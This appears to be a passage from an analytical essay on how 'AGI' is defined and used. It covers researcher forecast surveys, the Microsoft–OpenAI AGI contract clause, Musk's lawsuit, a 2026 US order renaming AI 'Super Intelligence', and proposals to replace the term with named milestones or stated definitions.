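| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The researchers got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, though people sometimes call the dates medians. The averaged curve for tasks reaches 50% in 2047.

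Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The respondents nevertheless put the milestone for occupations 69 years after the one for tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers, also found much later dates for occupations than for tasks, with an even chance of full automation only after 122 years.

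Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". However, the jobs most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, which counts a little against that explanation.

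Forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Some people estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others estimated the years by which certain probabilities would be reached. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Better definitions alone would therefore not make forecasts agree.

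Surveys also use different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A machine that could do 95% of those tasks that well would pass this test but fail the one in the 2023 survey, so a chart that plots both as "human-level AI" compares forecasts of different things.

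The dates forecast in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI three years later.

### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

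A contract like this needs a test that both sides can apply, and the phrase "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter doesn't supply one. According to a December 2024 report that Willison quotes, the companies had agreed in 2023 on the $100 billion profit threshold, which was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Under the contract, AGI would therefore be reached once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full, a test that is reasonable for protecting an investor but has very little to do with intelligence.

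The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A good deal still depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI, as did the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to the models.
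- The agreement to share revenue lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The panel addressed this conflict of interest but not how AGI was defined, which OpenAI's announcement left out. In February 2026, the two companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

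Two months later, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. The payment terms now relied on calendar dates instead of a disputed concept. Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, but that did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a process worth billions of dollars.

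### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman* reproduces part of his complaint, which alleged that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore fell outside the exclusive licence Microsoft had received in 2020. Musk cited Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

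That quotation would have helped either side, depending on whether a judge stressed "early version" or "incomplete". The choice of definition would have mattered just as much. GPT-4 met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but plainly not the charter's, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The licence also left the decision to OpenAI's board. Musk replied that the board had lost its independence and most of its expertise in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and most of its members then had to resign.

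Musk asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* said nobody knew how a judge or jury could decide this.

No court ever had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's later complaint, from November 2024, contained 26 claims, but Fortune (2026) reported that only two remained when the trial began in April 2026. By then the dispute was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit. In May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict did not decide whether his claims were justified.

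### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new name was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers had used "superintelligence" since the 1990s to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds.

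The order gives "superintelligence" a much wider meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the term covers everything the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. Spam filters and Deep Blue would both qualify. The White House argued that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence". That is a fair description of those systems, but the order also applies the new name to much simpler ones.

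The change of name leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) adds that agencies have no deadline for switching to the new term and need not change documents they have already issued.

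In early December, Giella found agencies using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". A State Department web page called one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

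Mixed vocabulary is a small nuisance on a website but a more serious problem when lawmakers use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence. In the order's vocabulary, a "ban on Super Intelligence" would ban all AI, including spam filters, which he does not intend. A court would look at the bill's definitions, but a voter who read only the headline could easily misunderstand it. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve the term for the most advanced language models, and only if they were close to the high bar it implies.

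### Naming milestones instead

Toner proposes dropping "AGI". She compares the concept to a cloud, which is useful for pointing out a direction from far away. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so people who use the term no longer mean the same thing by it.

She thinks people mostly use the word for two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for that she suggests saying so directly or using "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far from existing systems. The executive order has made that second option worse, at least in Washington. The other purpose is to predict a point after which everything changes. Here Toner wants people to name the event and explain why it would matter:

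- AI that fully automates AI research could lead to an explosive improvement in AI.
- AI as adaptable as humans could destroy jobs permanently.
- AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could dispense with them.
- Conscious AI should change how people treat it.

These milestones are clearer than "AGI" because each comes with a reason for caring about it. Self-sufficiency is the easiest of them to check, since one could count the people who still have to work in power stations and chip factories. "As adaptable as humans" again raises the questions of which humans, at which tasks and after how much practice, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

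Toner also suggests more vivid markers, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. That would be impossible to miss, but governments would need to act before it happened.

Even precisely worded questions can get inconsistent answers. Both questions in the survey of AI researchers were far more specific than "When will we have AGI?", and the answers still differed by decades. But because the questions were precise, Grace and colleagues could tell that the answers were inconsistent. If they had asked one group about "AGI" and the other about "real AI", nobody could have said whether the dates should match.

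### Giving up AGI as a goal

Changing the word would not satisfy Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), whose paper is called *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that AGI is a bad goal for a research field, and they describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- A shared word gives people the false impression that they share a goal.
- Vague goals lead to bad science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress.
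- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples.
- Money, fashion or luck selects the goal. The examples here are OpenAI's economic definition and the race for the top score on popular benchmarks.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off decisions about what it is for.
- Many communities and some academic disciplines have too little say, partly because so few organisations can afford the computing power.

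Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the fifth trap "generality debt", after the "technical debt" that builds up when programmers postpone necessary work on their code. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose model without deciding whether doctors should use it to summarise notes or to suggest diagnoses. Nobody tests it properly for either job, because the supplier has said it can do anything. The hospital still has to decide, and that may be harder once hundreds of doctors have found their own uses for the model.

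Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pursuing many specific goals and letting more people help choose them. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and they accept that Morris and colleagues did this with some success by setting out the disagreements openly. But they object that people usually want AGI to be a single vision for the entire field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully a researcher defines it.

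If the field must have one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as contested as AGI, because people disagree far more about what benefits them than about whether chess programs are narrow. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users, and that democratic deliberation can handle the remaining disagreements. These checks should work well for a screening tool with one purpose, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

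AGI has become harder to dismiss as a research goal since 2025. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, has produced systems that solve famous problems in mathematics and computer science. But AlphaFold came from a very specific goal. Together, these successes fit the recommendation to pursue several kinds of goal better than they fit a rule against pursuing breadth.

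### Levels and stated definitions

Morris and colleagues grade systems by level instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict, which helps when people disagree about degree. Someone who says a model is AGI and someone who denies it may both accept that it performs most tasks better than an unskilled adult but worse than a skilled one.

When Musk sued OpenAI, *Levels of AGI* had already classified the leading language models as "Emerging AGI". Both sides could have used that label, with Musk's lawyers emphasising "AGI" and OpenAI's emphasising "Emerging". A contract could avoid this problem by naming a level, a set of tasks and an examiner, but it would then not need the term "AGI".

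Another proposal would let everyone choose their own definition but require them to state it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The paper offers five criteria for judging whether a definition is fit to settle public claims. It adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

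Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological testing and efficient learning. Under an economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence of how much labour AI had replaced. Because the result depends on the definition, anyone making the claim has to say which one they are using.

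The AGI clause shows why the audit is useful. Two companies with money at stake wrote the definition, and they could change the terms whenever they both agreed. Until the panel of October 2025, OpenAI's board could decide whether the company had met the definition without any outside check. These facts make the $100 billion threshold a poor standard for a legislature to borrow, though they don't make it wrong for a private contract.

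The method has had little testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that other people must apply the criteria independently before they can be considered validated. Scoring a definition also takes time, and a chief executive launching a product has no reason to do it. The method is better suited to regulators, courts and journal editors, who can reject claims made without a definition.

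### Essentially contested concepts

It may be a mistake to expect any definition of AGI to be generally accepted. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that some concepts are *essentially contested*, meaning that competent people will keep disagreeing about how to apply them, and not simply because they are confused. "Democracy" is a standard example. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. Calling a country a democracy praises it as well as describing it, and the two people value different things about democracy.

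Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in the concept of intelligence. Calling something intelligent is praise, intelligence has many components, new cases can change how people understand it, and rivals use the word knowing that others dispute it. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general.

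Only part of the disagreement over AGI fits Gallie's account. Someone who uses "AGI" for a chatbot and someone who uses it for a machine that can do every job may have no real dispute. They are using one word for two things, as people do with "bank", and two words would solve the problem. But Chollet and the San Diego researchers disagree about whether slow learning counts against a system's intelligence. Each side thinks the other has missed something important about intelligence, so using separate words would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

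A lasting disagreement can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite earlier work on privacy arguing that continued debate about the concept helps it adapt to new technology. Debate about AGI has helped in similar ways, such as by leading people to distinguish skill from the ability to learn. But people writing contracts and laws need an answer by a certain date. OpenAI and Microsoft could not wait for agreement on what AGI means, and eventually wrote the years 2030 and 2032 into their contract.

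### The case for a vague word

Toner does not think vagueness is always bad. People manage to use vague words like "love", "justice" and "freedom". When every working system was as narrow as a spam filter, listeners could tell from the term "AGI" roughly what a speaker hoped to build, and more detail would have been guesswork. She quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's joking definition, "the big AI thing", which is probably close to what many people mean.

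A vague word also works well as the name of a subject. Researchers can attend an AGI conference without agreeing on a definition, just as biologists can study life without agreeing about viruses. Keeping the word vague also avoids giving companies a published test that they can train their models to pass. Lawmakers who need a firmer definition can use a separate term, as the European Union did with "general-purpose AI".

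These arguments support keeping "AGI" for conversation, conference titles and broad statements of ambition, but not for forecasts, contracts or announcements of success, where someone will later have to decide whether the statement was true.

### Clarifying one sentence

Take the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2030." Toner imagines three people who all think they are discussing AGI. One means o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, with access to tools such as web search. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans. The third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. Four questions bring out the differences, and the three might answer them as follows:

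| Question | o3 with tools | AI that runs civilisation | Conscious artificial brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: which tasks? | Most tasks that people do by reading and typing | Everything an economy needs, including mining and making chips | Whatever a person can do or learn to do |
| Level: how well? | About as well as an educated adult, with some mistakes | Well enough to keep essential services running | As well as an average adult |
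| Human likeness: in what respect? | None needed | None needed | Brain structure, way of thinking and consciousness |
| Agency: what does it do without instructions? | Very little; it carries out requests | It plans and acts indefinitely | As much as a person does |

For the person who means o3 by "AGI", the forecast came true in 2025. For the person who imagines AI running civilisation, it is a bold forecast, and the relevant evidence is about robots, supply chains and how long agents can work without supervision. High scores on written tests would support it only weakly. The third person's forecast looks very unlikely to come true, since scientists have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain.

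Forecasts also need to specify whether AGI "arrives" when it becomes feasible or when it is adopted. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to think about feasibility, but suspected that some had thought about adoption anyway. Someone who expects AI to be able to run civilisation could therefore say, "By the end of 2030, at least one company will be able to build machines that could keep food, electricity and chip production going for a year without human workers." Most people would probably disagree with this claim, but they would understand what it meant.
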